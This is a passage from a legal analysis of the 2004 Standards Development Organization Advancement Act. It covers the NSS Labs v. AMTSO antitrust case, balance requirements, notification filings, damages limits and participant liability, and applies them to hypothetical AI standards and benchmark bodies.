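### Who must prove that the Act applies

AMTSO asked the court to dismiss the suit. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. AMTSO argued, among other things, that it was a standards developer and so could not face per se claims. It said it had all five attributes in the Act's definition but conceded that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. Symantec and ESET wanted the same protection because they were members. NSS Labs replied that AMTSO was not a true standards body.

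On June 26, 2019, four weeks after the hearing, the Department of Justice filed a statement of interest, a brief giving the government's view in a case to which it is not a party. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, notes that the Department did not appear to be investigating AMTSO. The Department's antitrust chief, Makan Delrahim, had said earlier that he would scrutinize collective behavior in standards bodies more closely.

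The Department asked the court to treat section 4302 as an affirmative defense, which a defendant must raise and prove. It knew of no earlier decision on who bears the burden of proof under the Act, so it argued from general principles. AMTSO knew its own procedures best and could most easily produce evidence of them. Courts also read exemptions from antitrust law narrowly, and AMTSO had only asserted that it qualified.

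The Department also argued that even if NSS Labs had to prove that the Act did not apply, it had pleaded enough to continue, because it alleged that the vendors had easily outvoted the testers on this standard. The Department addressed only balance and took no position on the other attributes.

Symantec answered on July 8 that section 4302 does not exempt anyone from antitrust law and only determines which test courts use. This weakens the Department's second argument, because a defendant can still lose under the rule of reason, but it does not affect the first argument, about who holds the evidence. Symantec also acknowledged that there might be a factual question about AMTSO's balance, but said it did not matter because the per se rule would not apply either way.

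AMTSO told the court that the Department's reading would "eviscerate" the Act. Its law firm, Schwabe, wrote in a client update after the ruling that the Act would be of little benefit to standards bodies if they had to prove at trial that they qualified. Schwabe had just argued the motion for AMTSO, so this is an advocate's view, but the trial schedule supports it. The judge had set the trial for February 7, 2022, more than three years after NSS Labs sued. By then a small nonprofit would have spent heavily on lawyers, and a ruling that the per se rule did not apply would save it little.

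Schwabe overstates the point in one respect, because a body would not always have to wait for trial. A judge can grant summary judgment after the parties have exchanged evidence if no important fact is in dispute. A body with written procedures and a record of how each interest group voted could ask for summary judgment. It would still have to pay for the exchange of evidence, and a body with an uneven membership might not get the ruling.

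Others also disagreed about the burden. Commentary in The National Law Review, edited for the antitrust firm MoginRubin, praised the Department for seeking evidence, reasoning that a body's status depends on how it behaves, which a judge can't learn from the body's own description of itself. Baron and Larouche leave the question open but see good reasons to make the plaintiff disprove compliance.

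The Department has the better argument about evidence, because an outsider can hardly know how a private committee handled objections. But a court could address much of AMTSO's concern by taking up the question early and limiting the first exchange of evidence to the body's rules, members and votes.

### The August 2019 ruling

Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed all the claims on August 13, 2019, and gave NSS Labs leave to amend them. After reading the Department's statement and the replies, she concluded that "there may be factual issues" about whether the Act applied, and she did not decide whether it protected AMTSO.

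Freeman then observed that AMTSO's standard covered the information that testers and vendors must exchange, not how to conduct a test. She did not explain why this mattered. She may have doubted that such a document was the kind of standard the Act protects, which would be a separate problem from balance. An AI body that wrote rules on what evaluators and developers must tell each other could face the same doubt, and could respond by citing the broad definition of a standard in the 1998 circular.

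Judge Freeman did not need to resolve any of this, because the per se claims failed under ordinary antitrust law. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found none of the features of a per se illegal boycott in the complaint. The standard was voluntary, and AMTSO's members had passed it in an apparently legitimate vote. Its foreword gave a plausible account of how it would improve testing. NSS Labs had not shown that Symantec and ESET dominated any market, or even whether they made up 1 percent or 100 percent of its potential vendor customers. Freeman found no case in which a court had applied the per se rule to standard setting like AMTSO's.

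NSS Labs argued that it was challenging the vendors' agreement to boycott testers, not the standard. Judge Freeman could not separate the two in the complaint as written, but she allowed NSS Labs to amend it.

So AMTSO escaped the per se rule more easily under the general case law than it could have under the Act. A few paragraphs in the foreword were enough under the case law, while the Act would have required evidence about members and votes. Other standards bodies can't count on such an early ruling because, as Freeman acknowledged, some judges in her district prefer to choose between the two tests at summary judgment, when they have a fuller record.

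The rule-of-reason claims failed because NSS Labs had not made the necessary allegations. It had named markets for security software and for the testing of that software, but had not identified what buyers might use instead or alleged that the defendants had power in any of those markets. There was no sign that ESET had joined a conspiracy, and ESET had voted against the standard. AMTSO sold no security software and hired no testers. Freeman noted that a standards body can break the law if, for example, its standard results from coercion, but NSS Labs had not alleged coercion or anything similar. NSS Labs was also still testing without giving notice, so the adoption of the standard had not itself caused the injury, whether or not the vendors' boycott had.

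Baron and Larouche think Freeman may have been too lenient. A formally voluntary standard can bind an industry in practice, and the Supreme Court considered a standard's actual influence in the boiler code case. They also worry that if a stated good purpose and a voluntary label are enough, the quality of a body's procedures may not matter.

Their criticism would be stronger in a case about AI. A software tester can often buy a copy of the product, unless the license forbids testing. But if a model runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator needs the developer to keep providing access. If the leading developers all refused access to evaluators that ignored a shared standard, those evaluators could not keep testing as NSS Labs did. They would also have the kind of facts about access and market power that NSS Labs' complaint lacked.

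Based on the ruling, Schwabe advised standards bodies to explain in the standard itself how it helps competition, and to state clearly that its use is voluntary. According to the firm, Freeman also indicated at the hearing that members may discuss how to promote a standard without making it mandatory. These steps take an AI body very little effort, but they will not help much if its members agree to punish anyone who departs from the standard.

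### How the case ended

NSS Labs filed an amended complaint on August 31, 2019, and the remaining defendants moved to dismiss it on October 24. They argued that the amended complaint contained nothing new, according to Law360's *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc. et al*. On December 3, NSS Labs dropped the case without prejudice, which left it free to sue again. Its response to the motion was due the next day, according to Symantec's lawyers at Wilson Sonsini (2019).

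In a press release, NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had become "more fair and balanced in its structure" and that vendors were working better with testers. An AMTSO board member told TechTarget that the suit had been disruptive, expensive and without merit. AMTSO did not comment on whether it had changed its structure or policies. NSS Labs had an interest in presenting its withdrawal of the suit as a success, so the press release is weak evidence that the lawsuit reformed AMTSO.

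After defeating the suit, AMTSO tried to recover its legal fees, not under the Act but under a California law against suits that aim to silence people through the cost of litigation. In *NSS Labs, Inc. v. CrowdStrike, Inc* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California denied the request on April 21. AMTSO had filed the motion only as a backup in case the court refused to dismiss the amended complaint, and the court never had to rule on dismissal.

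### What balance requires

The Department doubted AMTSO's balance because vendors outnumbered testers among its members. AMTSO answered that anyone could join and that vendors outnumber testers in the industry too.

Baron and Larouche agree with the Department that AMTSO needed balance to qualify, but they point to its bylaws, which divide members into testers and non-testers. A testing standard needs a majority in each group, and enough members of each group must take part. Baron and Larouche consider this rule adequate in principle to protect the testers.

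In a hypothetical AI body with 36 developers and 12 evaluators, the same ratio as AMTSO's, 25 developers could pass a standard that every evaluator opposes if everyone votes and a simple majority decides. If each group had to approve separately, the standard would need the votes of 19 developers and seven evaluators, so six evaluators could block it.

However, the bylaws may not help AMTSO defend the standard at issue. The version that Baron and Larouche cite dates from May 22, 2019, a year after AMTSO adopted the standard and eight months after NSS Labs sued. NSS Labs claimed that vendors had outvoted the testers in 2018. A court would have needed to know which voting rule applied then and how the testers voted. As other evidence of fair treatment, AMTSO told the court that testers had sat on the working group, that all members could comment on drafts, and that a tester had run the public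 pilot.

Baron and Larouche connect balance to two antitrust dangers. Producers may use a standard to keep out a competing technology, and users can guard against this because they gain nothing from losing a better product. Buyers may also use a standard to impose terms on their suppliers, so suppliers need a voice. NSS Labs' complaint was of the second kind, since vendors buy testing services and the standard changed the terms on which testers worked. AMTSO instead described the dispute as a technical debate that had divided vendors and testers alike and that NSS Labs had lost. ESET's vote against the standard fits that description.

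Contreras is more skeptical of counting participants from each interest group. The first version of Circular A-119, issued in 1980, told standards bodies to invite a broad range of interested people, including consumers, small businesses and labor, but set no proportions. Two years later, the budget office removed the circular's procedural requirements because it considered them burdensome and costly. The Justice Department supported the change, calling the old rules "rigid" and urging agencies to promote open proceedings instead.

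Contreras also doubts that quotas work. In 1978 the law professor Robert Hamilton observed that ASTM's voting committees met their quotas, but smaller groups made up mostly of industry experts did much of the detailed drafting. Federal Trade Commission staff made a similar point in 1983 and added that bodies often put people in the wrong category. Some groups, such as consumers, lack the money or expertise to take part. A quota can also give a very small group as much say as a much larger one.

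That last objection applies to separate majorities too. In the imaginary AI body, six evaluators could block a standard that the other 42 members wanted. Whether this is a fault depends on what balance is for. If balance is meant to protect evaluators from terms that developers impose, a veto is useful, at least for standards that govern evaluators' work. If it is only meant to prevent domination, as Baron and Larouche understand Contreras to argue, a veto goes further than the Act requires. Contreras reads general antitrust law as requiring even less, only that nobody abuse an imbalance to distort the result.

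The three scholars later combined their work in *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021), which reports that balance has no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply it in very different ways. The paper cites 2019 guidance from the International Organization for Standardization, under which national standards bodies should not use quotas, because technical fields differ too much for a general rule, but should still seek balanced committees and prevent any group from dominating.

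Contreras has been legal counsel to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which does not use quotas, and Qualcomm, which has a large patent-licensing business, has helped fund the research center where Baron works. These ties do not undermine the history the scholars describe. Congress's finding about balance refers to domination, not equal numbers, which supports their doubts about a purely numerical test. But a body that relies on its voting rules should have them in place before it adopts a contested standard and keep a record of each group's vote count.

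### The Justice Department's statements since 2025

The Department has continued to file statements of interest in cases about standards and accreditation. In June 2025 it and the Patent and Trademark Office filed one in Radian Memory Systems' patent suit against Samsung. MLex's *DOJ, USPTO warn of anticompetitive harm in standards-development organizations* (2025) summarizes the agencies' concern about standards bodies controlled by large companies that use a technology and have market power. Such companies can act together as buyers to hold down what they pay. AI developers that buy evaluations could raise the same concern if they controlled the body that set the terms for evaluators.

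In October 2025 the Department filed a statement in Disney's suit against InterDigital, which owns patents on video compression. Disney accused InterDigital of promising to license the patents on reasonable terms and then demanding excessive royalties. The Department took no position on whether the court should dismiss the suit, but it argued that Disney had not adequately alleged market power. A patent does not give its owner market power merely because a standard includes it, and high prices alone do not prove harm to competition.

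That statement cites the 2004 Act. The Department warned that the rule of reason may not be appropriate if a standard is merely a cover for conduct such as price fixing, and pointed to the Act's exclusion of agreements that set or restrain prices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), filed in April in a dispute between Samsung and the memory company Netlist, attaches the Disney statement and repeats its main arguments.

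The Department has been tougher on associations that control access to a profession or a market. *DOJ Statements Highlight Antitrust Risks for Trade Associations and Accreditation Bodies* (Wiley Rein, 2026) describes two statements from December 2025. In one, the Department supported the view that the American Veterinary Medical Association's accreditation standards must comply with antitrust law, even though the government recognizes the association as an accreditor. In the other, about the National Association of Realtors, it argued that an association's rules can be agreements among competitors, and that rules which work like price fixing may be illegal per se. On the Department's view, government recognition would not give antitrust immunity to an AI body that certified models.

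In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice filed another *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2026), in a lawsuit by osteopathic physicians against the American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies doctors. The physicians had sued over a rule about who may vouch for candidates. The board argued that a professional organization can set standards without facing liability for monopolization. The Department replied that no such exemption exists. In a footnote it cited the Act's definition of a standards developer to show that Congress reserved some protections for organizations with openness, balance and the other attributes.

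The Department did not say in that footnote whether the board would qualify, or who would have to prove it. Neither the Disney statement nor the one about the board cites a court decision applying the Act. In 2019, Baron and Larouche found little precedent on the Act's procedural requirements, and the questions Judge Freeman left undecided still appear to be open.

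## Notification filings, single damages and legal fees

The Act's rule on legal fees, like the rule of reason, applies without a filing. Only the limit on damages depends on notifying the government. The Department of Justice's *Filing a Notification Under the NCRPA* (the initials of the 1993 Act), whose current version dates from April 2025, makes this distinction clear, as did a notice the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued when the 2004 Act became law.

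| Protection | Section of 15 U.S.C. | Filing needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of reason | 4302 | No |
| Legal fees from a plaintiff who sued unreasonably | 4304 | No |
| Single damages on federal claims | 4303(a) and (b) | Yes |
| Single damages on state-law claims | 4303(c) | Yes |

Some summaries of the Act wrongly make the rule of reason depend on a filing. The Congressional Record for June 10, 2003 shows Representative Sensenbrenner, the bill's sponsor, telling the House that all its protections extended only to organizations that disclosed their activities. Matthew Cantor and Adam Nyhan of the antitrust firm Constantine Cannon, in *Congress Limits Antitrust Liability for Standard-Setting Groups* (2005), describe the rule of reason as automatic in one passage and as dependent on a filing in another. A body that missed the filing deadline and believed it had lost rule-of-reason treatment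 might not argue for it, even though it still applied.

### Filing with two agencies

Under section 4305 of the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, the standards developer sends a written notification to the Attorney General and the FTC at the same time, within 90 days of starting work on a standard. The notification gives the developer's name and principal place of business and includes documents showing the nature and scope of the work. A joint venture must also name its parties and report membership changes, but a standards developer does not have to name its members.

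The Department of Justice also asks filers for a draft of the notice it will publish in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and the name of someone who can approve the final wording. Filers email everything to both agencies. A parent organization can file on a committee's behalf. In September 2004, the National Electrical Manufacturers Association did this for C18, an ANSI-accredited committee for which it served as secretariat.

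Section 4305 does not require the developer to show that it has the five attributes in the Act's definition. An AI consortium could file without mentioning the balance of its committees, and might first have to prove that balance years later in a lawsuit.

The Act also leaves the start of the 90 days vague because, as Cantor and Nyhan pointed out, it does not define "commencing" a standards development activity. Suppose the staff of an AI body sketch a benchmark in January, its board approves the project in March and a committee first meets in May. A plaintiff could argue that the activity commenced in January, so the body should count its 90 days from then.

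Many bodies work on several standards at once. A client advisory from the law firm Venable, *New Antitrust Protection for Standards Development Organizations* (2004), suggested that they list every current project in a single filing and update it regularly. Neither agency had taken a position on this or planned to issue guidelines. Venable thought that most organizations should file, because the notification needs little detail and many bodies already post their procedures and projects online. It made an exception for small bodies with no meaningful assets, because few people would bother to sue them.

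### Agency review and publication

According to the Antitrust Division's manual, staff read the notification to see whether it discloses anything that justifies a preliminary antitrust inquiry and whether it contains enough information for a public notice. They prepare the notice even if they open an inquiry. If required information is missing, they tell the filer promptly and publish nothing until they receive a proper notification.

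The staff then send the proposed notice to the developer and ask for any objections within two working days. If the developer and the staff can't agree on the wording, the developer may withdraw its notification, but only before publication. A withdrawn notification does not limit damages.

The agencies do not approve the standards work at any stage. The House Judiciary Committee described them in 2003 as enforcement "screeners", who do not rule on whether the work is legal. The committee preferred this to a certification system, which would have cost more, required the agencies to keep monitoring each body and created a risk that they would misapply the law. An FTC attorney told Venable that both agencies planned to leave challenges under the Act to private plaintiffs, although either could still investigate.

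Under section 4305, parties also cannot use the agencies' handling of a notification to argue that the developer did or did not break the law. They may use the fact of filing and publication as evidence only to show that the developer is entitled to the limit on damages. An AI body therefore could not tell a jury that the Justice Department had cleared its safety benchmark. According to the committee's report, a decision not to file creates no inference of wrongdoing under this section. The enacted text does not state this, but a plaintiff would have trouble proving much from a body's failure to use a voluntary procedure.

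The published notice identifies the developer and describes its work in general terms. Everything else in the notification is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, and the agencies may disclose it only in a legal proceeding, under a protective order. The same rule covers information the agencies collect while investigating the notified work. An AI body could therefore send the agencies details of a benchmark without making its secret test questions public, though it should rarely need to include the questions. The exemption restricts only government agencies, so a plaintiff could still demand the same documents from the body during a lawsuit.

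The agencies have 30 days after receiving a notification to publish the notice. The limit on damages takes effect on the date of publication or, if the notice is late, when the 30 days end. The second date matters because notices can be very late. Committee C18 filed on September 17, 2004, and the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2004) appeared 90 days later, on December 16. The limit still took effect on October 17, so it would have applied to a suit filed in November. More recently, Learn Laws' *IEEE Expands Standards Initiatives Under Federal Antitrust Protection, Signaling Broad Technological Development* (2026) reports a gap of 75 days for a filing by the engineering association IEEE.

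The Justice Department's filing instructions leave out the 30-day fallback and tell developers that the limit applies only after publication. Cantor and Nyhan read the Act correctly on this point, but the sentence that sets the effective date begins with the condition that the agencies publish a notice. If they publish late, the limit dates back to the end of the 30 days, but if they never publish, a plaintiff could argue that it never took effect. Section 4305 rules out court review of the agencies' failure to publish, so the developer should keep pressing the Department until the notice appears.

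### Late filings and updates

Bodies with work already under way when the Act became law had until September 20, 2004 to file. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) filed that day, according to a later Justice Department notice. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics filed one day after the deadline, but the Department still published a notice of the filing that November.

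Publication does not prove that the institute's filing was valid for its older projects. The staff check what a notification contains, and the institute may also have had newer projects within their own 90-day periods. Sensenbrenner and Representative Conyers put an agreed statement of legislative history into the Congressional Record in June 2004. According to that statement, disclosure "must occur" within 90 days for a developer to obtain single damages. The Act does not provide for extending the deadline or excusing a late filing.

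A standards developer that has filed once could argue that it may still file late for a project it forgot, because a separate sentence of the statute allows additional notifications for activities "not covered by the initial filing" and sets no deadline for them. A court would probably reject this argument, because the 90-day limit would then not bind anyone who had ever filed. A late filer has a better chance with its next standard, since new work starts a new 90-day period.

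The additional notifications mainly keep a filing current. The Department of Justice expects one within 90 days whenever a developer adds to or changes the work it has disclosed. The developer describes only the change and supplies documents to explain it. NFPA has used one to replace its whole list of standards projects, technical committees and conformity assessment work. Venable warned that a body that neglects its updates could lose the limit on damages.

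In its 2003 cost estimate for the bill, the Congressional Budget Office expected few notices. *The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004* (2007), by Matthew Topic, reports that a search of the Federal Register on March 11, 2007, found 297, some of them updates to earlier filings.

### When the limit applies

The limit itself is in section 4303 of the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. The defendant must be a standards developer, and the claim must arise from its standards development activity. The other conditions are:

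- the conduct that caused the loss falls within the scope of a notification;
- the plaintiff filed suit after that notification took effect;
- the conduct does not violate a court order or decree from an earlier antitrust case about the same conduct.

The second condition depends on the date of the lawsuit, not the date of the conduct. Suppose an AI body starts work on a benchmark on March 1 and files on May 30, the last permitted day. If the notice is published late, the limit takes effect on June 29. A company that sues on June 15 can seek treble damages, but one that sues on July 5 can recover only single damages, even if the body treated it unfairly in March. A body that expects a dispute has good reason to file in the first week of work.

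The condition about earlier orders covers those issued since October 11, 1984, when the original research act became law. If a court had ordered an AI body to stop excluding certain developers from its benchmark committee, and the body excluded them again, it would face treble damages even if it had filed its notification correctly.

Section 4303(c) also caps recovery under any similar state antitrust statute at actual damages, on the same conditions, so a plaintiff cannot avoid the limit by suing under state law. Section 4303(b) applies the cap to state attorneys general who sue under federal law on behalf of their residents. Without the cap, they could collect three times the residents' total loss.

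### What a plaintiff can still obtain

A plaintiff who wins against a notified developer recovers the full proven loss, the costs of the suit and a reasonable attorney's fee. The court also adds interest from the earliest date the plaintiff can establish an injury to the date of judgment, unless that would be unjust. The rate is the federal rate for unpaid court judgments, which follows the yield on one-year Treasury securities. Ordinary antitrust plaintiffs seldom get interest for the time before judgment, so this interest partly makes up for the loss of treble damages.

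Section 4303 does not restrict injunctions either. A court could order a body to withdraw a benchmark, reopen a vote or admit a company it had excluded. For a developer with a low safety score, a new test might be worth more than damages.

The Justice Department can still investigate and prosecute a developer that has filed a notification, and the FTC can still bring its own case. The text of the Act does not support Cantor and Nyhan's claim that it also limits the United States to actual damages. Section 4303 replaces the remedies in two other sections, one for private plaintiffs and one for states. It does not mention 15 U.S.C. 15a, which lets the United States sue for treble damages when a violation injures its own business or property. A federal agency that overpaid for AI systems because of an unlawful standard could apparently still seek three times its loss.

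### The Hydrolevel verdict, trebled and single

The jury in the boiler code case found that Hydrolevel had lost $3.3 million. Without a notification, the calculation is simple:

$3.3 million × 3 = $9.9 million

With a valid notification, the plaintiff gets the loss once, plus interest. At an illustrative rate of 4 percent a year, without compounding, five years of interest comes to:

$3.3 million × 0.04 × 5 = $0.66 million

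The total is then $3.96 million, 60 percent less than the trebled award. Annual compounding would raise it only to about $4.01 million. Even with compounding, the total would take 28 years at this rate to reach three times the loss, so a slow lawsuit does little to reduce the difference.

The trebled award would have taken about four-fifths of ASME's annual budget, and the single award about a third, which shows how much a notification could matter to a nonprofit of that size. These figures leave out legal fees and the earlier settlements, so they differ from the judgment the trial court entered against ASME.

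### A gap in the notification

An organization loses this saving if its conduct falls outside the scope of its notification. Suppose the Act had existed in 1971 and ASME had notified the agencies that it wrote and revised its boiler code, but not that it answered questions about the code. Hydrolevel's loss came from one of those answers, a letter. Hydrolevel could have argued that the notification did not cover the letter, and a court that agreed would have restored the $9.9 million award.

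An AI body could create a similar gap as it grows by notifying the agencies about a safety benchmark and later certifying models against it without filing an update. Suppose a developer then sues and proves the same total loss of $3.3 million, of which $2 million came from the benchmark and $1.3 million from a wrongful refusal to certify its model. If the court separates the two claims, the developer recovers $2.4 million on the benchmark claim, including interest, and $3.9 million on the certification claim after trebling.

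| Notification | Benchmark loss | Certification loss | Total award |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6.0 million | $3.9 million | $9.9 million |
| Benchmark only | $2.4 million | $3.9 million | $6.3 million |
| Both activities | $2.4 million | $1.56 million | $3.96 million |

The omitted program accounts for about two-fifths of the loss but adds $2.34 million to the award. The Act does not address a single claim that results from both covered and uncovered conduct, and the plaintiff would naturally ask the court to treble all the damages.

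A body might try to prevent gaps in its protection by describing its work very broadly, for example as "AI safety standards". The manual lets filers decide how much to disclose, but warns that their protection depends on an adequate notification. The Act also requires documents that show the scope of the work, and a broad label without them may not satisfy a court. Coverage depends on the notification itself, not the short summary in the Federal Register, so a plaintiff who has read only the summary may not know before suing whether a particular program is covered.

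A notification, however broad, can't extend the Act's protections to conduct that the Act excludes. The House Judiciary Committee wrote that disclosure would not protect per se violations. If an AI body told the agencies that its members planned to agree on prices for model access, it would gain no protection and would give the Antitrust Division a reason to investigate.

### When a developer can recover legal fees

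In an ordinary antitrust case, a winning plaintiff recovers legal fees from the defendant, but a winning defendant pays its own. Section 4304 changes this rule for suits over standards development activity, though less than some summaries suggest.

A plaintiff that substantially prevails still recovers its costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. The court must award the same to a developer that substantially prevails, but only if the claim, or the plaintiff's conduct during the case, was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith".

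In *Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004*, a slide presentation at ANSI's annual conference, Taffet (2005) told standards bodies that a substantially prevailing party would receive its fees, but left out the condition. Topic's article does the same. A body that relied on either could badly misjudge the cost of going to trial.

The "deep pockets" suit that NFPA's president described to Congress shows the rule's value and a weakness in it. The claim seems to have had no foundation, but the plaintiff dropped NFPA before any judgment, and the Act does not say whether a defendant dropped at that stage has substantially prevailed. NFPA might have had to litigate further to recover what it had spent.

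Section 4304(b) also lets a court reduce a winner's award for the winner's own behavior. Suppose a company wins its case against an AI body and is due $500,000 in fees, but its unreasonable document demands cost the body $120,000. The court could subtract that amount and award $380,000.

Congress excluded most participants from these legal fee rules and from the limit on damages, so members of the body generally can't use either if a court finds a violation.

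### Deterrence and consumers

Cantor and Nyhan accepted that legitimate standards work needed protection, but they thought Congress had made single damages too easy to get. Groups could present anticompetitive conduct as standard setting, file a form and escape treble damages. They expected many joint ventures to try this, whether or not they wrote standards, and warned of great risks to consumers. They wanted damages to be limited only after the agencies had briefly reviewed the notified conduct and decided that it deserved the limit.

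Arithmetic supports their concern about deterrence. Victims do not discover every violation or win every case. If they win damages for one violation in three, a body that causes a loss of $3.3 million can expect to pay $3.3 million under treble damages. Under single damages with the interest assumed above, it can expect to pay $1.32 million, much less than the harm. The Supreme Court had relied on deterrence in the boiler code case, and *Remedies and Standard Setting* quotes the Court's description of possible civil liability as a "powerful incentive" to prevent misconduct.

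While debating the bill, members of Congress stressed that it exempted nobody from antitrust law and that injured parties could still sue for their full loss. In the Congressional Record for June 2, 2004, Representative Robert Scott repeated the committee's view that nonprofits were unlikely to break antitrust law, and said that without the threat of treble damages they could do more to improve quality and safety and reduce costs. Representative Sheila Jackson-Lee added that consumers would benefit from standards that increased price competition and kept them from getting stuck with incompatible products.

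Representative William Delahunt overstated standards bodies' success in court when he said in 2003 that, as far as he knew, they won summary judgment in 100 percent of the cases against them, after spending heavily on the exchange of evidence. ASME had lost before a jury and in the Supreme Court. If Delahunt's figure had been right, treble damages would punish almost no real violations and would mainly frighten innocent bodies into settling.

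Cantor and Nyhan also overstated how automatic the limit is. A body must file a notification to limit its liability to single damages, but filing does not guarantee the limit. Topic notes that a plaintiff can still challenge in court whether the body meets the Act's definition, and a sham group with no balance or appeals process should fail to meet it. He adds that such a group has a strong reason not to file, since filing would draw the agencies' attention. That deterrent is weaker if the agencies mostly leave enforcement to private plaintiffs, as the FTC attorney told Venable. Topic found 297 notices, which shows that bodies used the procedure widely but not whether any of them abused it.

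A preliminary review would also have helped honest bodies, because an AI consortium with unusual procedures could have learned early whether the government thought it qualified, instead of waiting for a lawsuit. But the agencies would have had to examine voting rules and membership for hundreds of filings, and the committee had rejected certification partly to avoid that work.

Topic worries that companies may agree on a standard that suits them and ignore what buyers want. For instance, they might settle on a format too early to avoid the expense of competing to improve it. He argues that Congress meant to reserve single damages for bodies that represent consumers, though he doesn't object to single damages as such. He relies on ANSI's testimony about including consumer groups and on Circular A-119, under which federal agencies join standards committees both as buyers and to protect the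 public interest.

The Act's text only partly supports him. The findings require notice to affected parties and a balance of interests, but they do not name consumers. His argument is more useful for deciding when a court should worry about their absence. He would not require consumer representation for a standard that only informs buyers, who can still choose a product that does not meet it. He considers it critical when companies with market power also agree not to sell such products.

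By that test, an AI body could publish a safety benchmark without consumer groups on its committee, as long as each developer remained free to release a model with a low score. If the leading developers agreed to withhold those models, their customers would lose options without having had a say. Topic would accept a consumer organization, a government agency or honest market research as representation for those customers. For models sold to businesses, he would expect notice to the buyers to be enough, because they have the means and motive to take part.

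## Why member companies stay exposed

Filing a notification lowers the damages a standards developer can owe, but its members get no such protection. A company that helps write a standard still faces treble damages if it breaks antitrust law while doing so, and so does the engineer it sends to the meetings. Four provisions produce this result, and the Senate added or strengthened two of them late in the legislative process.

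### Four provisions on participants

The definition of a standards developer in section 4301(a)(8) of the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* excludes "the parties participating in" the developer. Section 4302 guarantees the rule of reason only for a standards developer's conduct, so it does not protect participants. Section 4303 likewise limits damages for the notified work of a standards developer "against which such claim is made", so the limit does not cover claims against a member company.

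Section 4303(e) keeps participants with a commercial interest in the work fully liable for antitrust damages. It identifies them by three conditions, and section 4304(c) uses nearly the same conditions to exclude them from the Act's rules on legal fees. If such a member loses, it must pay the plaintiff's fees under ordinary antitrust law, and it can't use the Act to reduce them even if the plaintiff litigated unreasonably.

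Section 108 of the 2004 Act, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code, bars courts from reading the Act as changing existing antitrust law for participants or for standards bodies that the Act does not cover. It also preserves the existing test for judging participants' conduct, whatever test applies to the standards developer.

The House bill contained sections 4303(e) and 4304(c) and a shorter version of section 108. The version the Senate Judiciary Committee reported in November 2003 still lacked the definition's sentence about participants and the words in section 108 about the test for judging members. The text the House accepted in June 2004, printed in the Congressional Record, had both. Without these additions, a company could have argued that a standards organization is simply its members acting together, or that a court must judge the members by the same test as the organization.

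A member that defeats a frivolous suit could still ask the court for its legal fees. Section 4304(a) lets any "party defending against" a claim over a standards developer's work recover fees from a plaintiff who sued unreasonably, and section 4304(c) excludes participants only if a court finds a violation. The plaintiff would reply that section 108 preserves existing law, under which a winning defendant pays its own fees. An innocent member would have a weaker claim to fees if the court found that another member had broken the law through the same work.

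### Who loses the limit on damages

Section 4303(e) preserves treble damages against a person, other than the standards developer, who meets all three of these conditions:

- the person participates in the standards work, directly or through an employee or agent, and a court finds an antitrust violation with respect to that work;
- the person is not a full-time employee of the standards developer;
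- the person is in a line of commerce likely to benefit directly from the work, or is an employee or agent of someone who is.

A company counts as a person, so an AI company that sends an engineer to a working group participates through its employee. An engineer on loan to the standards developer but still employed by the AI company would not be the developer's employee. The benefit only has to be likely, so the plaintiff does not have to prove that the company made money from the standard.

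The table applies the conditions to the people in the boiler code case and to two people who might help write an AI standard.

| Person | Participates directly | Not the standards developer's full-time employee | Business likely to benefit directly | Section 4303(e) preserves treble damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John James, executive at a maker of fuel cutoffs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| T. R. Hardin, executive at a boiler insurer | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
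| ASME's staff secretary | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI company's engineer on a working group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpaid academic with no industry ties | Yes | Yes | No | No |

James is the clearest case because his employer sold the product that competed with Hydrolevel's. If the Act had been in force and ASME had filed a valid notification, ASME would have owed $3.3 million before interest and fees, while James and his employer would still have faced damages of $9.9 million.

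Hardin's employer insured boilers but did not make cutoffs. A plaintiff could argue that an insurer benefits directly from a code that prevents explosions, because it pays fewer claims. Hardin could answer that this benefit is indirect, and that Congress was thinking of companies that make, sell or buy the products a standard covers.

The AI company's engineer meets all three conditions if the company sells models that the standard will evaluate. Volunteering for the standards developer makes no difference, because the engineer works for a company that is likely to benefit. The engineer is personally exposed too, although a plaintiff would normally pursue the employer, which has more money.

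### The unpaid academic

An academic who serves on a committee unpaid may still have a commercial interest. If the academic consults for an AI developer, a plaintiff could argue that the academic is that company's agent. The academic's university might sell evaluation services or license its own testing software. Any of these ties could satisfy the condition about business benefit.

Even without such ties, the academic can't be sure of owing only single damages. Section 4303(e) does not preserve treble damages against the academic, but no other provision clearly removes them. The academic's best argument is that section 4303(e) would be pointless if only standards developers could use the limit, since courts usually try to give every provision some effect.

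One reading of the Act would extend its damages limit to an academic who helps develop a standard. Section 4303(a) attaches the limit to a claim, so if a plaintiff brings one claim against both the standards developer and the academic, both could benefit. Section 4303(e) would then remove the limit for participants with a commercial interest. But a plaintiff might avoid the limit by suing only the academic.

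The definition is a serious obstacle to this reading because it excludes "the parties participating" with no exception for disinterested ones. Section 108 also preserves existing law for participants in general. The drafting history further weakens the academic's argument, since section 4303(e) was already in the bill when the Senate added the broader exclusion. The senators may have kept section 4303(e) as an extra precaution.

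Representatives Sensenbrenner and Conyers put a statement of legislative history in the Congressional Record that helps the academic somewhat. They wrote that the definition does not include "firms" participating in the work, and they did not mention individual volunteers. But the enacted word is "parties", and a court would probably give it more weight. An academic would be wise to ask the standards developer for a written promise to cover legal costs before joining a contentious project.

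### An agreement to deny cloud capacity

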